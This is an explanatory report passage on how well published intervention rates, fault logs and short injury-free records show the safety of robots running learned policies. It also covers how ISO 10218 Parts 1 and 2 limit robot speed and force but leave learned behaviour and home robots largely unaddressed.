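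Statistics on industrial robots in general are little better for this purpose. About 5 million are in use, but *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) notes that most deployed robots are single-purpose machines that repeat the same movements. Their accident rate is weak evidence about policies that choose new movements from camera images. More versatile robots may also make far more movements than a trial can test. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them correct, makes 100 mistakes a day.

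Developers of newer robots often publish intervention rates, or how often a person had to step in. *Habilis-β* (2026), which describes a vision-language-action model, typically runs the robot for an hour and counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. This measures how long the robot can work without help, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that freezes in an unfamiliar state from a jammed gripper or a nervous operator.

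The intervention rate also depends on when the robot or the operator decides to stop. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, recommends publishing the settings of any monitor with the rate, because changing a threshold changes the number of interventions even if the policy stays the same. An operator who steps in early may raise the rate while preventing injuries.

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) gives a much more informative record than a single rate, including the time and distance between interventions and the length of each one. The robots walked autonomously for more than 90% of the mission time, and most interventions took less than 20 seconds. The project doesn't report using learning from demonstrations for its robots' walking, so these results aren't evidence about that method.

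A count of interventions during operation can miss faults that are discovered only afterwards. In a factory test reported in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the robot made two faulty cable insertions during 5 hours and 10 minutes of motor production. Operators found them later in routine quality checks and corrected them by hand. Such faults could come from the robot's policy, a badly positioned part or a damaged cable, and counting them doesn't identify the cause.

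Short records are also weak evidence about injury rates. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate, T hours without one support an upper limit of about 3/T per hour at 95% confidence. An injury-free record of 5 hours and 10 minutes would limit the rate only to one injury every 1.7 hours, and 1,000 hours would limit it to one every 334 hours. The limit applies to the robot together with its supervisor. *ROSA* (2026) describes early factories with general-purpose robots as places where people handle the exceptions, so their safety record wouldn't apply to a home where nobody supervises the robot.

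These published records include no injury attributed to a policy trained on demonstrations encountering an unfamiliar state, but they are too short and too vague about causes for that to be reassuring. Regulators' crash and disengagement data on self-driving cars could help only where an entry includes how the software was trained and what caused the event.

Engineers can identify generalisation error only if the record includes the camera images, the commands and the condition of the hardware before the failure. If a robot drops a cup, for example, they could recreate the scene and have a person steer the same arm, with the same worn gripper pads. If the person also drops the cup, the hardware is probably at fault. If the person succeeds and the policy keeps failing, the policy is the more likely cause. Engineers could then compare the scene with the demonstrations to see whether the state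 was unfamiliar or the policy had failed to learn something it was shown.

### What the ISO standard requires

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, deals with untested states mostly by limiting what the machine can do. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, including emergency stops and limits on speed, movement, stopping time and stopping distance. For robots that work near people, it also covers speed and separation monitoring, which relates the robot's speed to its distance from a person, and power and force limiting, which reduces the harm from contact.

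These limits, like a safe set, can protect people in states that don't appear in any demonstration. A force limit applies whether the command comes from a fixed program or a neural network, as long as the policy can't override it.

None of the clause titles in Part 1 mentions learned behaviour, training data or generalisation. The standard requires verification and validation, which iTeh Standards' summary, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, describes as checking that the safety measures work under specified conditions. A speed limit can pass such a check without anyone testing what the policy does with an unfamiliar cup.

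ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete application, including the objects that the robot handles. Its introduction contrasts a small but hazardous load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, such as a box of tissues. The company that installs the robot must consider its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is harder for a policy that accepts spoken or written instructions, because a user can ask for a task that the installer never assessed. A robot can also create a hazard while staying within every speed and force limit, for example by putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

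Part 2 doesn't cover the cup robot in somebody's kitchen. It excludes consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and medical uses, as well as the hazards of a mobile base, such as one that carries a robot from the kitchen to the dining table. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues that standards need updating to cover newer designs, including legged robots and systems that combine learned perception with a small, predictable safety program. Such a program could limit force and speed in any state, but the developer would still need trials to find out how often the policy spills hot coffee within those limits.
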